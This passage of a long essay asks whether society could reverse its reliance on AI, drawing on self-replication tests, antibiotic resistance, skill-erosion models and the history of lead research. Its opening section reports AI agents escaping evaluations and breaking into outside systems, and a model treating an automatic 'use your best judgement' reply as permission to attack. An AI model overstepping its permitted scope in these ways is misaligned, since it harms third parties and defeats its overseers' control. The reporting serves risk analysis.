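A system that could copy itself to new computers might survive a ban without help from its makers or users. AISI tests for the skills this would take, such as paying for computing power, installing a copy of a model on another machine and keeping it running there. On 11 of these tests, the best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time.

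These are simplified tests of separate skills. A real attempt would require all of them, in order, without anyone noticing. If a system had a 60 percent chance at each of four stages and only one try, it would get through all four about 13 percent of the time, though a real system might get more than one try. The models AISI tested did better at the early stages than at the later ones. AISI uses the tests mainly to rule out self-replication, because a system that fails some of them probably can't copy itself in the real world. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score would not show that a model could self-replicate in the real world, or that it would try without being told to.

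More recent models have gone further. Mint's *AI Models May No Longer Need Data Centres To Self-Replicate* reports research that Anthropic published in October 2026, in which small models completed many of the steps needed to self-replicate. Some stronger models, including GLM-5.2, completed all of them in simplified tests. GLM-5.2 is an open model, so its developer could not withdraw it if it replicated itself outside a test.

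Evidence about what AI systems do without instructions comes from incidents. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills escaped the test and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes this and several similar cases, including one where Anthropic's models got into three organisations' systems after a testing environment was left connected to the internet. People had asked the systems in these incidents only to complete an evaluation, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026).

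AISI then studied this behaviour in a simulation that could not harm real computers. GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's newest model, completed an attack on a target outside the test in 29.2 percent of runs. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 percent, and GPT-5.5 never did. After AISI rewrote the instructions to state exactly which computers were part of the test, Astra still occasionally attacked others. It often asked for permission first, received an automatic reply to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval. AISI had switched off safeguards that OpenAI designed to block such attacks, so these rates do not apply to the public version. Astra may also have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

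Written instructions may therefore not be enough to restrict a capable AI system to its permitted uses, which is a problem for any ban with exemptions. A government that allowed AI in medicine but banned it elsewhere would need technical barriers around the permitted systems as well as instructions to stay within medicine.

The incidents and tests do not show that a system could survive a determined effort to shut it down. Breaking out of a test once is much easier than keeping copies running for months while cloud companies, network operators and police look for them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had a task to finish, and nothing in these accounts suggests they were trying to avoid being switched off. A system that was trying to might be more persistent, but it would still need computers to run on.

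### Chips, electricity and repairs

A model runs only while its chips have electricity, so an operator can stop it almost immediately by cutting the power. The stopped model leaves behind nothing like the chlorine that CFCs already in the atmosphere kept releasing after they were banned.

The largest AI systems run in data centres that can use as much electricity as a city, and the companies that supply the power know where these buildings are. The data centres also need technicians to replace failed parts, and pumps or fans to carry away heat. Many of them run ordinary software for banks and hospitals too, so a government could not simply disconnect the building. But AI mostly runs on specialised chips, which an operator can turn off separately.

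A ban could also restrict the supply of chips. The American company Nvidia designs most of the advanced ones, and TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes them. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Far fewer companies control this supply than controlled the supply of CFCs. But whereas DuPont could profit from CFC substitutes, Nvidia has no obvious replacement to sell if customers stop buying AI chips, so it would have as much reason to resist a ban as the makers of lead additives did.

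Chips wear out, so ending the supply of new ones would gradually reduce how much AI the world could run. If a tenth of the remaining chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, about 59 percent would be left after five years and 35 percent after ten. By comparison, the atmosphere would still hold about 91 percent of its CFC-12 after ten years without emissions.

Developers keep finding ways to get more from each chip, which would offset part of this decline. In August 2025 Epoch found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of the best models within a year. Millions of people own such cards, so if a government closed every AI data centre, many homes and small offices could still run something close to last year's best systems.

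One graphics card cannot process an insurance company's claims, though, let alone run a ministry. Controls on data centres and chips work best against the large-scale use that disempowerment would require, and least well against one person with a copy of a model. AI would be physically easier to stop than lead, asbestos or CFCs. Kulveit and his co-authors' argument is about whether anyone able to stop it would still have a reason to.

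### Antibiotic resistance

Doctors have already tried to reverse a harm that adapts: antibiotic resistance. An antibiotic kills vulnerable bacteria and leaves resistant ones, which then multiply, so the drug becomes less useful the more people use it. Using it less should reverse the process if resistance puts bacteria at a disadvantage when the drug is absent, which biologists call a fitness cost. For instance, resistant bacteria may grow more slowly than others.

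A short formula shows how much depends on this cost. Let R be the number of resistant bacteria for each susceptible one, and let c be the advantage that susceptible bacteria have each month once nobody uses the drug. Then after t months

R(t) = R₀ / (1 + c)^t

where R₀ is the ratio at the start. Suppose half the bacteria are resistant, so R₀ is 1. If c is 5 percent, about 15 percent of the bacteria will be resistant after three years. If c is 0.5 percent, it will be about 46 percent, and if resistance costs nothing, the share will stay at half however long doctors avoid the drug.

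Finland reversed a rise in antibiotic resistance. In the early 1990s, resistance to erythromycin was growing among group A streptococci, bacteria that cause sore throats and skin infections. Officials asked doctors to prescribe fewer macrolides, the family of drugs that includes erythromycin. Seppälä, Klaukka and colleagues (1997), in *The effect of changes in the consumption of macrolide antibiotics*, report that use fell by just over 40 percent, from 2.40 daily doses per 1,000 people in 1991 to 1.38 in 1992, and then stayed low. They examined more than 39,000 samples from across the country and found that the share of resistant bacteria in throat and pus samples fell from 16.5 percent in 1992 to 8.6 percent in 1996.

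Doctors in Kronoberg County, Sweden, made a much deeper cut. They agreed to avoid trimethoprim, a common treatment for urinary infections, for two years from October 2004, and prescriptions fell by about 85 percent. *Little evidence for reversibility of trimethoprim resistance after a drastic reduction* (Sundqvist et al., 2010) reports that resistance barely changed in *E. coli*, the usual cause of these infections. Later reviews disagree on the direction of the change. *Drug resistance reversal* (Pennings, 2026) reports a slight fall, while *Utilizing collateral effects of antibiotic resistance to sustain antibiotic efficacy* reports a slight rise.

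One reason for the failure was that resistance to trimethoprim did the bacteria little harm. One Health Trust (2010), a research organisation, summarises the finding as no detectable loss of fitness. In *Molecular Characterisation of Trimethoprim Resistance in Escherichia coli and Klebsiella pneumoniae*, Brolund, Sundqvist and colleagues (2010) looked for the resistance genes in 320 resistant samples of *E. coli* from before, during and near the end of the restriction. The mix of genes stayed about the same, which also suggests that none of the common ones did the bacteria much harm.

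Other antibiotics also helped the resistant bacteria survive. Of the samples that resisted trimethoprim, 78 percent also resisted ampicillin, a relative of penicillin. Each time a patient took ampicillin for another infection, the drug favoured bacteria that resisted both. The drugs that doctors prescribed more of after giving up trimethoprim may have had a similar effect. They included some ciprofloxacin, and 26 percent of the trimethoprim-resistant samples also resisted a close relative of ciprofloxacin.

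Finland also differed from Kronoberg in changing its prescribing nationwide, and researchers followed the results for four years. Kronoberg is a single county, so people could keep bringing in resistant bacteria from areas where doctors still used trimethoprim. Its restriction also lasted only two years. A longer restriction might have helped, but probably not much. Pennings notes that Britain cut prescriptions of another group of drugs, sulfonamides, by 98 percent during the 1990s, and resistance to them in *E. coli* was still high in 2004.

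The Finnish success may not be entirely due to the policy. *Decline in macrolide resistance rates among Streptococcus pyogenes causing pharyngitis in children* reports that resistance fell in Italy although use of the drugs had stayed fairly stable, and cites a study from Slovenia where resistance rose while use declined. Strains of these bacteria come and go for reasons unrelated to antibiotics. In Belgium, one resistance gene accounted for 1 of 81 resistant samples in 1999 and 36 of 47 in 2009, according to *Antimicrobial Drug Use and Macrolide-Resistant Streptococcus pyogenes, Belgium*. Finland's decline is consistent with resistance that put bacteria at a disadvantage when the drugs were used less, but changes in the strains circulating could explain part of it.

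Some reversals are hard to attribute to chance. Malawi stopped using the malaria drug chloroquine in 1993, and over the next ten years the parasites there became susceptible to it again. Other countries in southern Africa had similar results. When Vietnam replaced another malaria drug, piperaquine, in 2020, resistance fell from over 80 percent to almost nothing in a year and a half, probably because resistance greatly reduced the parasite's fitness. Pennings chose these cases to show that reversal is possible, and warns that researchers may never publish many of the failures.

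In all these cases the harm was an adaptation to the drug, and withdrawing the drug removed the harm only when the adaptation had become a disadvantage. Dependence on AI might behave similarly. An insurer that has replaced its claims staff with AI is well adapted while AI is available. If a ban covers every system that could do the work, the insurer will have to hire people or lose customers to rivals that kept their staff. But if the ban covers one company's system and the insurer can use another, having no claims staff is no disadvantage, just as resistance to trimethoprim was almost no disadvantage to the bacteria in Kronoberg. Foreign competitors that still used AI would also weaken a ban's effect, as bacteria from neighbouring counties may have done.

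The comparison has limits, because bacteria adapt only by dying and multiplying, while firms can plan. Firms could prepare for a ban by keeping some staff, or lobby against it before it took effect. Swedish doctors also had no way to make resistance more of a disadvantage for bacteria, but a government can tax firms that keep no trained people, or require firms to show each year that they could do the work without AI.

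## Losing the skills needed to go back

A society could lose the ability to manage without AI even if it kept the right to stop using it. Parliament could pass a law tomorrow requiring doctors to read every X-ray themselves, but training a radiologist takes more than ten years, and other radiologists have to do much of the teaching. Similarly, a tax on firms that keep no trained people works only while there are trained people to hire.

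Two mathematical models from 2026 describe when such a loss would become hard to reverse. In both, people can get trapped, though for different reasons, and little data supports either model.

### A threshold in AI capability

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, describe a population by two numbers. H is human skill, from 0 (none) to 1 (full competence), and D is delegation, the share of tasks that people hand to AI. Skill changes according to

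dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first part is learning, at a rate set by α. People learn only from the tasks they still do, so this part includes the factor 1 − D. They learn faster if they already know something, as knowing algebra makes calculus easier to learn. They slow down as they approach full competence. The term ε, set at 0.01, represents the schooling that lets people start again from nothing. The second part is forgetting, which happens at rate β and increases with delegation.

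Delegation changes according to

dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD²(1 − D)

K is the AI's capability, on the same scale as H. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are and when others delegate. γ and δ set the strength of these two motives. Delegating lowers people's skill, which makes the AI look better by comparison and leads them to delegate more.

For any K below 1, a population can settle at full skill with no delegation or at no skill with complete delegation, depending on where it starts. Park and colleagues simulated 100 people over 200 steps, with some random variation. These people began with a skill of about 0.8 and delegated about a tenth of their tasks. Their average skill at the end depended heavily on K:

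| AI capability (K) | Average human skill at the end |
|---:|---:|
| Below 0.80 | Above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.59 |
| 0.90 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 |

Skill falls most steeply around K = 0.85. Park and colleagues placed real systems on this scale by dividing each model's scores on four professional tests by those of human experts. GPT-4 scored 0.86 in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.96 in 2025, so today's systems would be well past the threshold. But test scores tend to exaggerate how well a system can do a whole job.

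The threshold also depends on how skilled people are at the start. In this model, AI mainly attracts people it outperforms, and the simulated people start at 0.8, so a threshold slightly above that is not surprising. A population that started with more skill could probably tolerate better AI. Park and colleagues call the threshold a hypothesis that follows from their equations, and nobody has observed one.

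Their data cannot settle the matter. They estimated how quickly students, doctors, pilots and users of satellite navigation forget skills, but they based each estimate on a single measured decline, and the model could have matched a decline of any size. They also fitted the model to school mathematics scores in 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. The fit is close, but they used internet access to represent delegation, and they accept that the fit cannot show what caused scores to fall.

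Their most alarming claim is that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover. They calculate that skill would take about 2,000 time units to climb from zero to one half after people gave up AI completely. Their own equation gives a much shorter time. With D = 0 and their standard values of α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, it is

t = ln[(0.5 + ε) / (0.5ε)] / [α(1 + ε)] ≈ 92

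The figure of 2,000 equals 1/(αε), which assumes that learning stays as slow as it is at the start, but in the equation learning speeds up as skill returns. Elsewhere in the same paper, Park and colleagues put recovery at 77.8 units, close to the shorter figure of 92, which is less than eight years if a unit is a month. At their standard rate of forgetting, 0.03, skill would take about 150 units of complete delegation to fall from 1 to 0.01, so recovering half of it would take less time than losing nearly all of it.

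The trap in this model therefore comes mostly from the second equation. As long as the AI is available and better than they are, people keep delegating and never begin to relearn. Taking the AI away would make them relearn, but their work would be poor for years. Even brief interruptions help, because each one makes people practise. When K was 0.9, average skill ended at 0.13 with perfectly reliable AI and at 0.35 with AI that failed a quarter of the time.

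### Who still has the skill

Renaud Lambiotte, a mathematician at Oxford, follows individuals instead of averages. In the model of Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, each person works either with AI or without it. Those without AI earn s, their own skill, which lies between 0 and 1. Those with AI earn b, whatever their skill. Skill then changes according to

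ds/dt = λ(1 − s) without AI

ds/dt = −λs with AI

where λ is the speed of both learning and forgetting. Now and then each person looks at someone else chosen at random and, if that person works the other way, copies them with probability

½ + (w/2) × (their earnings − own earnings)

where w is the weight people give to earnings. Let x be the share of people using AI, m the average skill of those who do not, and r how often people reconsider. Then

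dx/dt = r × w × x(1 − x)(b − m)

AI spreads when b is greater than m. The skill of AI users does not appear in this condition because it does not affect what they earn, so nobody can see it.

A population of experts has m = 1, so AI spreads among them only if it beats expert work. Going back is much harder. The first person to give up AI has almost no skill left, earns little, and may return to AI before relearning much. Such people attract enough imitators for the population to go back only if b is below a second threshold, roughly ρ/(1 + ρ), where ρ = 2λ/r. If λ is a fifth of r, the formula gives a threshold of 0.29, and a fuller calculation gives 0.32. A population that had already lost its skills would therefore keep using an AI with b = 0.6, even though the same AI would not spread among experts, a form of hysteresis caused by the loss of skill.

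The threshold for going back depends on how fast people relearn but not on how fast they forget. Doubling the speed of relearning raises the threshold from 0.32 to 0.49. Faster forgetting does make it easier for a population to become dependent. With b at 0.6, the share of AI users at which this happens drops from 71 to 48 percent when people forget four times as fast.

Lambiotte also finds that average skill cannot predict whether a population will go back. Suppose two towns each have 1,000 workers, of whom 700 use AI. In each town 600 workers are experts and the rest have no skill at all. With b = 0.6 and ρ = 0.4, the outcomes implied by his simulations are:

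| | First town | Second town |
|---|---:|---:|
| Experts among the 300 working without AI | 300 | 120 |
| Experts among the 700 using AI | 300 | 480 |
| All experts | 600 | 600 |
| Where the town ends up | Nobody uses AI | Everybody uses AI |

In the first town, everyone working without AI earns 1, so AI users, who earn 0.6, copy them. In the second, people working without AI earn 0.4 on average, so AI users don't copy them. Instead, those working without AI gradually switch to it, while the experts who already use it lose some of their skill. An expert who works without AI has about three times as much influence on the outcome as one who uses it. This difference would not show up in a survey finding that 60 percent of workers could still do the job unaided.

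Temporary low prices can also have permanent effects. Lambiotte raised b from 0.6 to 1.2, as low prices might, and then returned it to 0.6. He also let a few people switch at random. After 15 time units of cheap AI, none of his 20 simulated populations stayed dependent, but after 17 units all did. If people reconsider about once a week, 17 units is roughly four months.

Lambiotte has not fitted the model to data, and its results depend heavily on how AI's usefulness varies with skill. If AI is more useful to experts, as it is in many jobs, skilled users earn more and the trap weakens. In one version of the model, the range of b in which populations could get stuck shrank from a width of 0.24 to 0.05 when AI users' earnings also rose by 0.4 for each unit of skill. The people in the model also cannot act together. If a law withdrew AI from everyone, nobody would have to be the first to go back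 alone, and the remaining problem would be how long everyone took to relearn.

### How long relearning takes

The two models make opposite assumptions about relearning. People with the least skill learn slowest in Park and colleagues' model and fastest in Lambiotte's. A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. If learning depends entirely on remaining skill, and nobody delegates, then

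dH/dt = αH(1 − H)

and the time needed to get from a starting skill H₀ to one half is ln[(1 − H₀)/H₀]/α.

| Starting skill | Time to reach 50%, if learning depends on remaining skill | Time to reach 50%, under Lambiotte's rule |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 4.6/α | 0.68/λ |
| 20% | 1.4/α | 0.47/λ |

This is an illustration, since nobody has measured α or λ for a society. Under the first rule, a population that kept a fifth of its skill would recover more than three times as fast as one that kept a hundredth. Under Lambiotte's rule, keeping a fifth instead of a hundredth would shorten recovery by less than a third.

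Lambiotte's rule seems closer to the truth for a person who is out of practice, such as a pianist who has not played for ten years. There is good reason to prefer the other rule for a whole occupation, because experts train newcomers. Suppose a country needs 10,000 surgeons and each surgeon can train two more every five years. If it started with 2,000, it would have 6,000 after five years. If it started with 100, it would have 2,700 after fifteen years and would take twenty to pass 5,000, half the number it needs, even if nobody retired.

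### What experiments have found

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and co-authors (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. They compared examinations done without AI, 795 in the three months before it was introduced and 648 in the three months after. The share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent.

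This was an observational study, so something other than AI may explain the fall. The patients differed between the two periods. The centres also did about three-quarters more colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) concludes that such evidence does not establish how large or lasting the harm is.

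A Norwegian trial found no loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The trial counted examinations that found at least one polyp (any growth on the bowel lining) of 5 millimetres or more:

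| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors did about as well at the end as at the beginning, but they had gained up to two years of practice, which could have hidden some loss of skill. The experienced doctors had found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have come to rely on it. Their results are also consistent with a true fall to about 23 percent, which would be proportionally almost as large as the Polish one. The trial ignored polyps under 5 millimetres, so it could not detect a decline in finding them. The Norwegian result makes a large, general loss of skill less likely, but it does not refute the Polish study.

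Other experiments concern people who are still learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks using Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none of them had used before. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The programmers who had used AI averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent, according to PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity*. The AI users were not clearly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

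How programmers used the assistant seemed to affect how much they learned. Four who had it write all their code averaged 39 percent on the quiz. Seven who asked it only about concepts and fixed their own errors averaged 65 percent, almost the same as those who worked without AI. These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so curiosity may explain the difference. The trial came from Anthropic, which sells coding assistants and had no commercial reason to want this result.

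*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three larger randomised trials with 1,222 people in total. In the most carefully controlled one, participants practised fractions for several minutes, some with AI. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three problems. Those who had used AI solved 71 percent of them, compared with 77 percent for the others. In a similar trial on reading comprehension, those who had used AI answered 76 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 89 percent for the others, and skipped more questions.

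Fifteen minutes is too short a time to forget how to add fractions, and the AI users had practised less and may have been annoyed to lose their helper, so these trials show a short-term drop in effort and readiness more clearly than a loss of skill. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so they do not know whether the effect lasts until the next day. There is fairly good evidence that people learn less when AI does the work for them, weaker evidence that experts lose skills they already have, and no evidence on what happens after ten years of use. Earlier evidence from customer support suggests that AI use can also build skills, since workers kept some of what they had learned from an AI assistant when it broke down.

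### Skills that organisations brought back

By 2006 the US Navy had stopped teaching sailors to find their position at sea by measuring the height of stars above the horizon with a sextant, because satellite navigation made the skill seem unnecessary. Officers then began to worry that an enemy could jam or hack the satellites. The Navy resumed teaching the skill to ships' navigators in 2011, and in 2015 the Naval Academy restored the subject with a few hours of lessons.

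This recovery was easy because the skill had survived. Merchant officers still had to learn it for their licences, the government still published tables of star positions, and many older naval officers remembered how to use them. The Navy also needed the skill only as a backup, so a few hours of teaching were enough. Making every ship depend on sextants again would have been much harder.

Recovering Fogbank was much more expensive. Fogbank is a secret material in some American nuclear warheads, and a plant in Tennessee made it until 1989. When the government wanted more in 2000 to refurbish old warheads, it found that the plant had kept few records and almost all the people who knew how to make it had retired or left. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, reported in 2009 that production problems had cost $69 million and helped delay the refurbishment by about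 a year.

Engineers rebuilt the process from the records they had, but the new material was not right. They eventually found that the material needed an impurity that had been in one of the original ingredients, and that modern cleaning methods removed it. Better records would have helped, but they could not have included the impurity's role because the original workers did not know it mattered.

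Tacit knowledge is sociologists' term for knowledge that people have but cannot fully put into words. For *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed weapons designers and concluded that weapons design depended on judgement passed from person to person. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but still took about four years to build its own. Much of that time went into producing the plutonium, so a lack of tacit knowledge does not explain the whole delay.

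MacKenzie and Spinardi drew the hopeful conclusion that if a whole generation stopped designing nuclear weapons, later designers would partly have to reinvent them. The same could happen to AI after a long ban, as the people who knew how to build it retired, though surviving copies of the models would make reinvention easier. But the ban would have to last through the years when human skills were weakest before this loss of AI expertise helped.

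### Whether the losses would matter

Losing a skill often does little harm. Few people can now use a slide rule, and engineering has not suffered. If AI does a job reliably and nobody ever needs to withdraw it, training people for that job wastes years of their lives. This is a good reason not to preserve every skill, but people disagree about whether withdrawal will ever be necessary.

Some of the skills needed to replace AI are also useful while it remains in use. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the two groups differed most on questions about finding errors in code. People need that skill to check an AI's work, so losing it would weaken their control over the system as well as their ability to replace it.

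A related objection is that people could spend the time AI saves them learning something more valuable. Park and colleagues tested this by adding a second skill to their model. When AI could do only the first task and people spent all the saved time on the second, their overall skill ended slightly higher than before. When AI became good at both tasks, both skills collapsed. This result follows from the model's assumptions, and the model leaves out skills that people keep up for pleasure, as chess players have done since computers began to beat them. However, playing chess for fun does not maintain the skills needed for jobs such as claims handling.

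Relearning is also usually faster than learning. In the 1880s the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of meaningless syllables and found he could relearn them faster, even a month later. Harry Bahrick (1984) found that people who had studied Spanish at school still knew a good part of it decades later. Park and colleagues allow for this by raising ε. With ε at 0.25, which they consider realistic for individual memory, recovery takes 28 time units instead of 77.8.

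This helps only people who once had the skill. If careers last 40 years and no newcomers learn to work without AI, a quarter of the people who have the skill will have retired after ten years and half after twenty. Newcomers may already be learning differently. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that recent groups of learners practise in a way that resembles AI-assisted work, while established groups have not changed in the same way, though it could not show that AI caused the difference.

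Records and AI tutors could shorten that training. Firms now keep far more records than the makers of Fogbank did, including video and detailed computer logs. An AI that had learned a job from millions of examples might be able to teach some of it, but the tutor's design would matter. In a trial by Bastani and co-authors (2025), access to GPT-4 during mathematics practice lowered high-school students' scores on a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers avoided most of that harm.

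A government could use AI tutors to teach the lost skills only if it either trained people before withdrawing AI or exempted the tutors. It would also need some people who could judge whether the tutors were right. For example, a trainee surgeon can learn anatomy from a machine, but only someone who can already operate can tell whether the trainee is ready to operate alone.

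## How lead, asbestos and ozone loss escaped detection

People have to notice a harm before they can respond by retraining surgeons or withdrawing a technology. Lead interfered with the research needed to notice its harms. It contaminated the laboratories where chemists measured it, and for about forty years the companies that profited from leaded petrol paid for most American research on its dangers. Pessimists argue that AI could damage research into its own harms and that the chemicals did not, but the second claim is wrong for lead, at least.

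Detecting a slow harm depends on four conditions, each of which failed at some point with lead. Researchers need an unaffected baseline for comparison and an instrument that the harm does not distort. They must be free to report what they find, and the people who receive the report must be able to act on it.

### Lead in the laboratory

Clair Patterson, an American geochemist, began measuring lead in 1948 to help find the age of the Earth. Uranium decays into lead at a known rate, so the lead in meteorites can show how long ago the solar system formed. Tilton (1998), in *Clair Cameron Patterson*, recalls the dusty laboratory at the University of Chicago where he and Patterson worked as students. Stray lead kept getting into the samples, and Patterson did not reach his answer of 4.5 billion years until 1953.

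Clair Patterson kept stray lead out of his samples by cleaning everything that touched them. At the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) he worked in filtered air, and his staff wore gowns and masks. He redistilled his chemicals because he did not trust their purity (Smith, 2015, *Getting the lead out*). Chemists also run "blanks", repeating the whole procedure without a sample. Any lead in a blank must come from the laboratory, so they subtract that amount from their results.

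Other laboratories underestimated how much lead they were adding to their own samples, which hid most of the pollution. Suppose an ancient bone contains 1 unit of lead and a modern bone 100, but the laboratory unknowingly adds 100 to each. The chemist measures 101 and 200 and concludes that lead has doubled, when it has risen a hundredfold. Before Patterson's work, most experts believed that industry had at most roughly doubled the lead in the environment.

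Settle and Patterson (1980), in *Lead in Albacore*, blamed analytical error for hiding lead contamination in tuna for decades. A government fisheries laboratory had found 400 nanograms (billionths of a gram) of lead per gram of fresh tuna and 700 in canned tuna, less than twice as much. Settle and Patterson measured 0.3 in fresh tuna and 1,400 in canned, more than 4,000 times as much, and traced the difference to the solder in the cans. When the fisheries laboratory analysed fresh tuna prepared at Caltech, it found only 20, so most of the excess lead in its earlier result probably got in while the fish was being prepared.

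In 1965 Patterson published a paper arguing that toxicologists had mistaken typical levels of lead for natural ones. Caltech's *Lead*, a summary from that October, gives his estimates of how much lead a person absorbed each day:

| Source | Natural conditions (micrograms) | American city, 1965 (micrograms) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Food | 1 | 20 |
| Water | 0.05 | 1 |
| Air | 0.004 | 10 |
| Total | 1.05 | 31 |

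City dwellers were absorbing about 30 times the natural amount of lead, and smoking a pack and a half a day added another 10 micrograms, from insecticide on the tobacco. Patterson put the average American's blood lead at 0.25 parts per million, a third to a half of the 0.5 to 0.8 at which doctors expected poisoning. He calculated that the natural level was about a hundred times lower than this average, which would mean that nearly all the lead in people's blood was pollution.

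Patterson's estimate of the natural level of lead in people was the weak point in his 1965 argument, because he had no uncontaminated human remains to measure. He inferred the level from the amounts of similar metals, such as barium, in people and their surroundings. He had better evidence about the source of the lead. Los Angeles air, San Diego petrol and snow from a remote mountainside all contained the same mixture of lead isotopes, but prehistoric sediment off California contained a different mixture.

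### Kehoe and the burden of proof

Patterson's main opponent was Robert Kehoe, a doctor whom General Motors had hired in 1924 to investigate deaths among workers making the lead additive. The next year the US Surgeon General held a conference on whether leaded petrol endangered the public. Kehoe promised that the makers would stop selling it at once if anyone showed it was an actual hazard, but said nobody should discard such a useful product because of mere opinion. Another doctor suggested that the companies should instead withhold it until someone had shown it was not poisonous. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) describes how Kehoe's rule prevailed for about four decades.

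In 1926 a committee of seven experts reported that there were "at present no good grounds" for a ban, but warned that long exposure might cause chronic disease and said the research must continue. The Public Health Service declined to pay for it and left it to the industry. Kehoe became director of a laboratory the industry built for him at the University of Cincinnati and medical director of Ethyl, which owned the patents on the additive. By the early 1970s American cars were burning gasoline containing over 270,000 tons of lead a year.

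Under Kehoe's rule, the companies with most to lose from the discovery of a hazard were paying for the search. It was still reasonable to ask for evidence, because nobody can prove that a substance is absolutely safe, as a defender of leaded petrol pointed out in 1975, and a government that banned everything under suspicion would ban many harmless products. But other governments had acted on less complete evidence about lead paint. By 1934 nine countries and the Australian state of Queensland had decided to ban or restrict it, according to *Round and Round It Goes*, a paper on childhood lead poisoning.

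Kehoe's studies also lacked a comparison group that had not been exposed to lead. Needleman (1998) explains in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* that Kehoe first compared workers who handled the additive with others in the same factory, who were breathing some of the same lead. When critics objected, he tested villagers outside Mexico City. He found lead in their bodies too and concluded that its presence was normal, although his own measurements showed that they were eating from dishes that contained lead.

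In 1966 Kehoe told a Senate committee that lead in Cincinnati's air had declined since the Second World War even though traffic had grown. His laboratory had taken a larger share of its early samples than of its later ones in industrial areas, which could have produced the decline by itself. He also treated lead poisoning as something a person either had or did not have, and said doctors had not found it in young children with less than about 80 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. UNICEF's recent count of exposed children starts at 5 micrograms per decilitre. Patterson told the same committee that harm increases gradually with exposure, so many people could have damage too slight for a doctor to diagnose.

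Kehoe reviewed Patterson's 1965 paper and recommended that the journal publish it, so that everyone could see how little Patterson knew about biology. But Patterson told Needleman that visitors from Ethyl had tried to buy his support with research money, that he had then lost contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute, and that some Caltech trustees had tried to get him dismissed. This is his own account, written 27 years later to an ally. According to University of Chicago Magazine's *Immeasurable*, he could continue because he had other funding, including from the Atomic Energy Commission and the National Science Foundation.

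Officials also lacked legal authority. The Surgeon General said at the opening of the 1925 conference that no federal law would let his service restrict leaded petrol even if it proved harmful. The Clean Air Act of 1970 allowed the new EPA to regulate fuel additives. The agency then commissioned a report from the National Research Council, which left Patterson off its panel and let scientists from DuPont, a maker of the additive, write important sections. The panel found no conclusive evidence that ordinary levels of lead in the air raised blood lead. The EPA still announced in 1973 that it would cut the lead in petrol by 60 to 65 percent.

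### The evidence from children's teeth

Patterson had shown that people carried far more lead than was natural, but not that it was harming them. Most doctors thought lead poisoning was a short, treatable illness, according to PBS's *The Man Who Warned the World About Lead*. Herbert Needleman, a child psychiatrist, suspected that lead also harmed children who had never seemed ill. Blood tests mainly show recent exposure, but teeth retain lead from earlier years, so he collected milk teeth shed by schoolchildren in two towns near Boston.

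In 1979 Needleman and his colleagues published a comparison of 58 children with high levels of lead in their teeth and 100 with low levels. After adjusting for differences such as the mother's intelligence, they found that the high-lead children scored about 4 points lower on an IQ test and did worse on tests of attention and language. Teachers, who did not know the lead levels, had also rated more than 2,000 pupils. The more lead a child's teeth contained, the more likely the teacher was to describe the child as distractible or disorganised.

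Critics said that Needleman had left out too many children and had not properly separated the effect of lead from that of family background. An expert panel advising the EPA concluded in 1983 that the study neither supported nor refuted his claim. He reanalysed the data, and the agency came to accept the result. In 1991 two psychologists who had worked as expert witnesses for lead companies accused him of scientific misconduct. Investigations by his university and the federal government found mistakes but no misconduct.

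Later research made the argument about this one study much less important. In 2005 researchers combined data on 1,333 children from seven long-term studies and found that IQ fell by about 4 points as blood lead rose from 2.4 to 10 micrograms per decilitre. These studies may understate the total harm, because they compare children who have more lead with children who have less, and by Patterson's measurements both groups had far more than their distant ancestors.

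### What asbestos companies knew

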